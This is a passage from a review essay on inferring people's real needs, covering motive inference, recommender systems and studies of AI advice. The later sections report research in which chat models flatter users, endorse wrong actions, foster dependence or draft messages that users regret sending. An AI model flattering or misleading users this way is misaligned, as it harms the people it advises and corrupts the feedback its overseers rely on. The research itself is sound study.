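With so few participants, the difference between the last two models in the human study could easily be due to chance. The untrained model slowed people down on two of the four tasks, a reminder that wrong guesses can do harm. Keeping several hypotheses open was important. When the model could name only its best guess, the speedup for simulated people fell from 19.1 to 10.3 percent.

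These experiments test whether a model can tell what someone is trying to do, such as set a table, but not whether the person needs to do it. The reward favours hypotheses that explain the person's actions, so a model trained this way on the smoker's evenings would have good reason to conclude that she wants to smoke.

### Inferring motives from a week on the computer

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the needs behind people's tasks. Their system takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days and describes what the person did. A language model then looks for patterns and tensions in these descriptions, proposes motives for each day, and repeats the process across days. One observation can support several motives. Doing a lot of administrative work might suggest that someone overcommits, if they also keep volunteering, or that they are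 putting off something harder, if important tasks are piling up.

Nine participants rated statements about themselves, some from this system and others from General User Models, an existing method that mostly reports facts and habits. On a scale from −3 to 3, this system's statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, while the older method's averaged −0.37. For accuracy, this system averaged 1.30 and the older method 1.72. That difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but a study this small can't show that the two were equally accurate.

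The researchers then gave the inferred motives to one AI agent and only the task details to a second, and 12 other participants rated what the agents proposed to do for them. For a student writing a report on AI and social media, the second agent offered an outline. The first agent had inferred that she switched to social media when the work felt uncertain, so it offered to break the report into small steps with clear endpoints and scheduled breaks. Across 35 tasks, participants rated the first agent's proposals higher for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 versus 3.84 on a seven-point scale). Both agents scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

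This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can infer the motive behind a task, and some participants were impressed. One said that an inferred motive "would take a therapist multiple meetings with me" to reach. But people are poor judges of descriptions of themselves. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people will rate a vague personality sketch as strikingly accurate even when everyone has received the same one. The description "Aspires to engage deeply with the material but relies on AI when short of time" would fit many students. A simple check would be to show participants statements inferred from another person's screen and see whether they rate those lower. The proposals also need further testing, because participants rated most of them before anyone had carried them out.

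The system also made errors. It observed one participant only during her spring break and mistook her holiday behavior for her usual behavior. It told another that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed about the tension but didn't think it was a problem, although he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray. The judgment that research ought to come first must have come from the model, because the screenshots could only show how he spent his time.

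### How well people do it

Medicine offers a fairer standard for an advisor than perfect mind-reading, because when patients can't speak for themselves, doctors ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, pooled 16 studies in which the people who would decide for patients tried to predict which treatments the patients said they would accept in imagined situations. They were right 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed the matter with them beforehand.

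These people may have known the patient for decades, and they are answering questions about life and death. An advisor with only a few messages to go on should be modest about its guesses. But 68 percent accuracy is not high, and a statistical prediction might match it. A patient preference predictor uses facts such as age and sex to estimate what a patient would want, based on what similar people say they want. Early estimates suggested that even a crude version would be about as accurate as relatives. In 2024, the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's writing and past decisions.

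Such a predictor would mainly add information about how people in general choose in situations the family has never faced. It may also avoid some of the relatives' biases, since they sometimes predict what they would want themselves. But one justification for using it is that an unconscious patient can't answer questions. That doesn't apply to an ordinary advisor, who can ask the user who wants to resign.

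### A test that could settle it

Most of the studies above check a model's guesses against a known goal in a simulation or against what a person says at the time. A test of whether an advisor can infer needs would compare the advisor's guesses with the judgment people reach later, when they have the relevant facts and have had time to think.

For the resignation letter, the advisor would estimate, before replying, how likely the user is to regret the decision in three months, and record that estimate. Researchers would then make sure the user saw the relevant facts, such as how long their savings would last, and ask three months later whether they regretted the decision. If the advisor gave 300 such users a two-thirds chance of regret, about 200 should regret it. The follow-up surveys that Anderson and colleagues proposed for their wellbeing mode could be used to collect the answers.

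The user must not see the guess, and ideally it shouldn't affect the advice. Otherwise the advisor could make its guess come true, as Thomas's doctor could. Researchers would also have to separate bad decisions from bad luck, perhaps by asking whether the user would choose the same way again given only what they could have known at the time. The test also makes the normative assumption that later, better-informed judgments are the ones to trust. Someone who thinks people merely get used to whatever they chose will not accept that assumption.

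The advisor's score would mean little without something to compare it with. Baselines could include a rule that always takes the request at face value, a guess based on what most people in the same position end up thinking, and a close friend's prediction. The most important comparison is with the user's own forecast on the day. If the advisor can't beat that forecast, it may still know a fact worth mentioning, but it has no grounds for thinking it understands what the user needs better than the user does.

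## What recommender systems show about choices and interests

Companies have been guessing what people want, on an enormous scale, for about two decades. A recommender system chooses which videos, posts, films or jobs to show someone, usually by predicting what that person will click on, watch or reply to. Normally nobody asks whether the guess was right. But researchers have sometimes asked, and several companies now do so routinely, so the record of how behaviour and stated wishes come apart is much longer here than it is for AI advice.

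### An impulsive self and a reflective one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces its model of an online platform with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips, which the host then refills. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Like the well-meaning host, the company that runs the platform wants its users to be as well off as possible, but it can only see how long they stay.

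In the model, a user looks at a series of items, such as short videos, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it allows for the time that the impulsive self is going to waste. Four quantities matter:

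- ***v***, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- ***W***, the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes
- ***q***, the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more
- ***p***, the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call moreishness

A visit has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the reflective self gains *v* − *W* from each item. Then it has had enough, but the user carries on for as long as each new item hooks the impulsive self. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs the user *W*. Adding the phases together gives

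length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the first phase lasts five items and is worth 5 to the user. The table shows what happens if the company makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| *p* | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
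|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tracked only visit length would think it was doing better and better until the user suddenly deleted the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform varies only *p*, the value of *p* that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with zero welfare. This may be why people who announce they are quitting a platform are often among its heaviest users.

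Longer visits can also mean that the videos have improved. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.875, a visit lasts eight items and is worth 8 to the user, whereas a visit of the same length in the table was worth 2. The company can't use visit length to distinguish these cases, and neither could a well-meaning outsider who built a tool to re-rank the videos using the same data.

Appealing to impulse isn't always bad either, because more tempting videos are often also more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, so *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. Welfare then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5 and then falls to zero, while visits keep lengthening, to nearly 14 items. A company that pursued engagement would help its users at first and then harm them, and its engagement figures would not show the change.

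The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Any inference from behaviour needs a normative assumption like this. The model also leaves out addiction in the full sense, because using the app today does not change how much the modelled user wants it tomorrow.

### Recommending what people will actually choose

An obvious remedy is to recommend whatever the reflective self values most. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, explain why this can fail. When Netflix still posted DVDs to its customers, one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it four months later, unwatched. (The same person eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight.)

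In this model, every item has an enrichment, its real value to the user, and a temptation, its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, and their options include things they could do elsewhere.

Suppose someone gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6. A serious documentary has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, so its pull is 4.6. Scrolling through another app has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8, so its pull is 5.2. If a film service recommends only the documentary, this person will scroll instead and get an enrichment of 1. If it recommends a good thriller that scores 6 on both, the pull is 6, so they will watch it and get an enrichment of 6.

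Now suppose the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2. Its pull is 4.8, so the person again chooses the thriller, but this time the recommendation has made them worse off. The service should have recommended nothing, or something dull enough that the person would still have revised. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply this idea in a rule for suggesting outings. The system suggests an outing only if the user is likely enough to gain from it after accounting for the time and money spent on the journey. They tested the rule on simulated travellers.

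The best strategy in Anwar and colleagues' model is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for what the person will actually choose. This strategy did better than methods that ignore temptation, both in simulations and on a well-known set of film ratings. To estimate enrichment and temptation separately, they assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate a film than when they pick one. This is plausible for films, which people rate after watching, but less so for ratings given on impulse.

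### What it costs users to steer

Users who know that an algorithm is learning from them can try to teach it by ignoring items they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In the paper's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to open an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to spend on it.

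Suppose that a tempting item holds a user's attention for 10 minutes and a more worthwhile one holds it for 4. An algorithm that maximises the time she spends will keep offering the tempting item unless she opens it less than 40 percent of the time, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. She therefore has to turn down some items she would have benefited from to get better recommendations later. Other users make this harder, because the algorithm starts from what users in general seem to want, and many of them do prefer the tempting item.

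Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. People who look further ahead than that can steer the algorithm towards what they value. For everyone else, steering isn't worth the sacrifice, so they go along with what the algorithm offers. The horizon can be long, but it shrinks considerably if users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that does nothing for them except show that they aren't interested.

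Few people send such signals in practice. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where 18 people from platforms, universities and one research institute shared what they knew about ranking. On most of the seven major platforms that took part, at most a few percent of users used any control over ranking other than following accounts. One platform had increased the share as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find.

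### Twitter's ranking and what its users said

The best test of whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want comes from a February 2023 study of Twitter (now X). For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

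The table gives the main differences between the engagement ranking and the chronological one, in standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.)

| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |
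| Anger the author expressed, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, politics only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |

Across all topics, people slightly preferred what the engagement ranking picked, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. So the study doesn't support dismissing clicks as evidence of what people want. The ranking failed on politics, where it chose much angrier tweets and people said they wanted them less. Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological one.

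Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They took the 20 or so tweets each person had judged and put the ten most wanted at the top. Compared with the engagement ranking, the new lists contained less anger and partisan hostility, and reading them made people happier.

The improvement also made the feed more one-sided. Almost all the hostile tweets that dropped out were attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Tweets by political opponents also became rarer. People were getting what they asked for, and their opinion of their opponents was no better than after reading the engagement ranking. The researchers could reduce the hostility without this side effect by breaking ties in favour of the less hostile tweet. That may well be a good idea, but it reflects the researchers' preference rather than the readers'.

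By contrast, the Facebook audit in the previous section found that ranking by what users said they valued would have shown them more posts from friends of another race or religion. One explanation is that people who favour their own race or religion do so automatically and would rather not, while people who favour their own party still endorse doing so after thinking about it. If so, correcting for impulse will remove only the biases that people would rather not have.

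This part of the study was exploratory, and each person's pool contained only about 20 tweets, half of which came from the engagement ranking. With a larger pool, people might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users are. The study covers a single moment, so it can't show what a year of either ranking would do.

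### Surveys, quality and coming back

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already surveying some users about individual items and training models to predict how other users would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and users' actual answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

Much of the workshop was about retention, or whether people keep choosing to use a platform. Participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention compared with chronological order. In two experiments from 2020, a roughly chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20 percent and on Instagram by 10 percent over three months. Participants also thought that retention increases further with many quality signals, which are scores that are the same for every user, such as the estimated likelihood that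 a post is clickbait.

When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than among users without the change. Facebook instead removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

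Both results are based only on people's behaviour. What people did over a few weeks conflicted with what they did over months or years, so a company that trusted the early figures would have been wrong even about later behaviour. The two-selves model offers an explanation. In that model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of a person's welfare than a long visit. It is still weak evidence, because the user in the table keeps returning whether a visit is worth 5 or 2.

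The evidence on item surveys is thinner. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but others were not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Almost any post passes when users are asked whether it was "worth your time", and people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. Participants pointed out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that supports a change it already wanted.

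Changes to ranking typically shift broader measures of how people's lives are going by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Ranking may have little effect on wellbeing, or its effects may be too slow and uneven for such experiments to detect.

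More recent work uses survey answers directly in training. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Under some videos, users see the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5 percent of views, and people answer fewer than 2 percent of the time, so at most one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

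In ordinary training, billions of clicks would outweigh these answers. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate part of the model on the answers to predict which of two videos would satisfy a user more. A further training step brings the main ranking closer to those predictions. They tested the system for seven days in two settings, on about 5 percent of traffic. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9 percent in one setting and 0.5 percent in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent. Watch time also rose, by 0.6 and 0.5 percent.

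Li and colleagues take the extra watch time as a sign of lasting value. It might be, but in the two-selves model, videos that are hard to stop watching would lengthen visits too. It's hard to tell which explanation is right because the question appears once someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. At that point the viewer is like a guest halfway through the chips, who would probably say they were satisfied. Li and colleagues also treat the close match between answers and behaviour as evidence that the answers are valid. But the closer the match, the less we can learn from the answers about cases where behaviour misleads. Asking people the next morning would be a better test, though even fewer of them would answer.

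### When choices are the better evidence

So far, stated preferences have mostly served to correct conclusions drawn from behaviour, but behaviour may also show where stated preferences are wrong. A person who orders *Lawrence of Arabia* and leaves it unwatched for four months may have chosen it because they would like to be the sort of person who watches it, and the delay may better reflect what they want. On this reading, stated preferences are often aspirations, and a system that follows them will give people worthy things they don't really want.

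*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) shows how easily aspirations get into the data. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to react to eight posts in a mock news feed. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to reliable sources but didn't react to them any more often. In later interviews, 20 of them each built a feed for one of three imaginary users: a young activist, an undecided voter or a young conservative. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than random orderings did.

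Unlike the re-ranked Twitter lists, these feeds kept a mix of political views, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. But their participants were choosing for someone else, and people who would give a stranger balanced news may not want to read it themselves. When Milli's participants judged tweets for their own feeds, they preferred tweets from their own political side.

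The study also can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had shown one. Their test for it was easy to meet. They counted someone as having a gap if the person reacted to low-quality news and then gave that type of post one coin or none, even though an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

Four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep its users. The other two said they wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, and meant it, but didn't know which sources were reliable.

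*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger support for trusting choices. It reports two experiments run with the French public employment service, which emailed 102,314 job seekers in March 2022 and 150,000 in June 2023. Of these, 18,947 took part in the first experiment and 30,973 in the second. Each participant received ten job recommendations from an algorithm chosen at random. Because everyone received recommendations, the experiments compare algorithms and don't show whether recommendations help people find work.

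One algorithm matched vacancies to the criteria that job seekers had given when they registered, such as occupation, skills, distance and pay. A second used past hires to predict who would be hired. On average, the first algorithm's top vacancy ranked 4,403rd on the second, and the second's top vacancy ranked 2,027th on the first. An application for a typical job recommended by the first algorithm had about a 2 percent chance of success, compared with 6 percent for the second.

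In the first experiment, the list ranked by stated criteria did worst. People clicked on 4.2 percent of its jobs and applied for 0.45 percent. A mixture did best. It discarded the half of the vacancies where the person was least likely to be hired, ranked the rest by the stated criteria, and raised clicks by about 15 percent. People also rated the first two jobs they saw out of ten. Even by these ratings, the list based on what they had said they wanted came last, and the mixture came first.

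The second experiment tested algorithms that had learned from past applications. Two of them produced about twice as many applications as the stated criteria did, which is less surprising because one was designed to predict applications and the other used those predictions.

In theory, even applications are an imperfect guide. The value of showing someone a vacancy is the probability that they apply, times the probability that the application succeeds, times how much they gain if they get the job. Suppose people shown job A apply 10 percent of the time and 2 percent of their applications succeed, while for job B the figures are 5 percent and 6 percent. Job A attracts twice as many applications, but showing it leads to a hire only 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for job B. In the model, the gain from getting the job is nearly the same for both at such low application rates,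 so job B is the better recommendation.

Bied and colleagues estimated how much this matters and found that ranking by predicted applications was only modestly worse than the best possible ranking. This is encouraging for learning from choices, but they estimated people's welfare from the applications themselves, after allowing for the chance of success, so their method could not detect whether people apply for jobs that make them miserable. Very few participants were hired through the recommendations (only three in the first experiment), so the study provides little evidence about how the jobs turned out.

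The stated criteria may also have performed poorly partly because of the form. The employment service decided how much each criterion counted, so a job seeker who cared mostly about pay had no way to indicate that. Occupation and skills together made up two-thirds of the score, while pay made up less than 7 percent.

Differences in how much effort and thought choices take help reconcile these results. Applying for a job takes an hour and some thought, far more than lingering on an angry tweet. People at the workshop had noticed the same difference, and said that effortful or intentional acts, such as writing a long comment or saving a post for later, tend to better predict whether someone will stay. Some choices provide almost no evidence of preference because they mostly reflect the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when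 they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent kept them hidden when it was already on.

Stated preferences also vary in how well they reflect what a person wants. In France, asking people to rate a particular vacancy out of ten proved more useful than a form about their ideal jobs, because they had something definite to react to. A person's opinion about what a stranger should read is an even weaker guide to what that person wants.

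### What carries over to conversation

The ambiguity about long visits also applies to chat models. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying real progress. A long conversation may help a student but not an engineer who needs one fact. A developer who counted messages would have the same problem as the company with the moreish videos. An advisor that ends each reply by offering something intriguing to discuss next may be raising *p* much as autoplay does.

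Advice can go unused, like the unwatched DVD. The woman who wants cigarettes after a bad day could go for a five-kilometre run, but she almost certainly won't. Phoning a friend for ten minutes might be a less impressive suggestion, but she might do it. An advisor has to consider what the user is likely to do instead of following its advice. It should also be open about this, since quietly leaving out the best option because it expects the user to refuse makes part of the decision for them.

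An advisor can learn from the French experiments to separate what someone would like from what they are likely to get. The user who is about to resign has said a lot about what they want from work. Their chance of finding a better job within three months matters just as much, and they may not know what it is.

Steering should take much less effort in conversation. A viewer has to reject video after video to make the kind of point a chat user can make by typing "stop reassuring me". Workshop participants thought generative AI might let users describe what they want in their own words, but doubted that people who ignore a simple button would write whole sentences. That doubt applies less to an AI advisor, since its users already write sentences to ask for help.

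The advisor can also ask questions and, unlike a survey box under a video, follow up on the answers. But the answers reflect the user's state of mind at the time. If the advisor asks the woman tonight whether she wants the address of the shop, she will say yes, and she may well also say yes if it asks whether she still wants to give up smoking. The advisor chooses the wording and timing of its questions, and these can matter as much in a conversation as in a survey.

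Retention, the most useful signal that recommender companies have found, is much less useful for judging advice. People return to a video service they enjoy, but someone who got excellent advice about resigning may have no reason to return, and someone whose worries the advisor keeps feeding may return every night. Recommender companies also learn from choices that the same person makes thousands of times. Most people resign only a few times in their lives, so an advisor can't learn from repeated resignations how a particular user tends to feel afterwards.

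Finally, a person scrolling through a feed hasn't asked for anything in particular, so an algorithm has to guess what to show next. The evidence above is about which guesses work best. An advisor starts with a request, and the fact that clicks can mislead doesn't show that requests do. Writing out a request usually takes more thought than lingering on a post, but how much more depends on the message. A user who writes "quitting tomorrow" may have planned it for months or may have typed it as quickly as other people click.

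## Does users' approval of AI advice track what serves them?

Users can show that they approve of advice by pressing a thumbs-up button, thanking the advisor or coming back with their next problem. If they reliably approve of advice that serves them, an advisor can fairly safely answer requests as stated, because users will notice bad advice and go elsewhere, and training on their ratings will improve the model. If they often approve of advice that harms them, these corrections fail, and the advisor has more reason to raise concerns or serve users' longer-term interests. One reason to doubt that approval is reliable is that users, like the raters whose judgments train preference models, usually give it before they know how things turned out.

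### Ratings of real conversations

The largest body of evidence comes from users of Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with a false picture of their situation, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. They distinguished three kinds of distortion:

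- **Reality distortion.** The user could come away with false beliefs, for instance because the model confirms that colleagues are plotting against them.
- **Value judgment distortion.** The user hands a moral judgment to the model, such as whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable.
- **Action distortion.** The user hands over an action that ought to express their own values, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as the model wrote it.

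Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, especially because the difference between mild and moderate decided whether a conversation was flagged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent each for society and culture and for health and wellness, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk when people ask for personal advice.

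These rates measure the potential for harm. If a user asks the model to make several important decisions and follows its answers, the conversation may be flagged even if every answer suits the user. Feinberg argues that a competent adult is entitled to hand over a choice, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself.

They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed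 no regret and kept believing them. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted or judged against their own values, but above average when there were signs that they had come to believe something false.

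The low ratings follow partly from the classifier's criteria, which included expressions of regret. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. If someone doesn't know that the advice has misled them, others can't detect the problem from their approval.

This evidence is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who asks for a script and gets a well-written one may give it a thumbs up for the writing. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

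### Testing a preference model

High ratings for such conversations matter more if the models used in training also score them highly. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit disempowering replies, such as a direct verdict on a question about the user's own values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated 32 answers to each prompt.

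The test used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N answers and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. With N = 1 the preference model has no influence, and its influence grows as N increases. The share of disempowering answers among those kept would therefore rise with N if the model favoured them and fall if it penalised them.

The share hardly changed in either direction. So this preference model did not favor disempowering answers, as the thumbs-up ratings suggest users do, but it did little to prevent them either. The prompts were deliberately unrepresentative, and the grading was noisy. The grader sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". A model could learn to add that phrase without giving users any more say.

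### Being told you are right

Experiments can show how the same people would have reacted to different advice, which ratings from real conversations can't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time, even though the community had judged every writer to be in the wrong.

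The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale, for the first of the two imagined-scenario experiments and for the chatbot experiment.

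| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one. In the second imagined experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its approval influenced them just as much.

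The imagined conflicts give the clearest sign that users can approve of bad advice. Most outsiders thought the writer had behaved badly, yet participants gave higher ratings to the reply that said otherwise. The real conflicts are harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones and nobody established who was right. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have been at fault.

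It also matters what the sycophantic chatbot was compared with. In a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. People might reasonably dislike a chatbot that condemns them whatever they say. Without a neutral chatbot or a group that received no advice, the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from flattery and how much from condemnation. (The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval.)

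Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, and a second step removed any validating language from its replies. In one study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or leave them less able to see the other side, compared with a conversation with the neutral one. Blaming the other person is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that condemnation may account for part of the earlier effect.

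People still prefer sycophancy to neutrality. In another of these studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which, and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

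This makes the preference look less like a mistake. Feeling understood after a bad day is a real benefit, and a hedonist would count it as one. A user's thumbs up may accurately reflect that a conversation was comforting, but a developer who treats it as evidence that the advice was good is making a mistake.

Some users seem to mistake flattery for an honest answer. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "honest". Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" presumably wants to know, so a flattering reply doesn't answer the request even if it satisfies the user. People who think an advisor should answer the question as asked can therefore object to sycophancy as strongly as anyone, but they can't cite users' satisfaction as proof that the advisor has answered it.

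### Approval over weeks

Most people who use an AI for advice do so more than once. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could cause some harm.

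Participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and more understanding than the other two. But those who used it were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. Their remaining preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's, or 0.19 standard deviations.

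Both effects are small, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. The sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them, and their mood was no worse. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to a smaller gap between how understood participants felt by the chatbot and by the people around them. Friends who sometimes disagree may seem less satisfying when compared with the chatbot. If so, users could rate a chatbot highly in every session even as it made something else in their lives seem worse, and ratings of single sessions wouldn't reveal that effect.

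Repeated use can also change ratings for reasons unrelated to the advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had no personal information. If people approved of advice because it suited them, we would expect ratings of the first two versions to rise most over the week.

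Changes in how competent, useful and close people found the model came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, though personalisation did affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. Because everyone talked to an AI, the study can't fully separate the effect of repeated use from other changes during the week, such as the daily topic. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a regular user's rating as purely a judgment of the advice.

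People may also approve of each answer but dislike the pattern the answers form. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people ask a model to settle a subjective personal question for them. This includes asking it to interpret someone's motives, judge who is right, make a decision or write a personal message. Someone who asks "Should I quit my job?" is treating the model as an oracle, but someone who asks for ways to think about quitting isn't.

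The researchers analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people had donated from their own chat histories. Over time, these people treated the model as an oracle in a growing share of their subjective personal questions. The researchers also analysed 68,000 prompts from two public collections. Some types of oracle request became more common in one, and younger users made more of them in the other.

The donors had underestimated how often they did this. After seeing a report on their own use, they often expressed surprise and dissatisfaction, and resolved to do it less. They had behaved in a way they didn't endorse, like the Twitter users who didn't want the political tweets that engagement ranking had picked for them.

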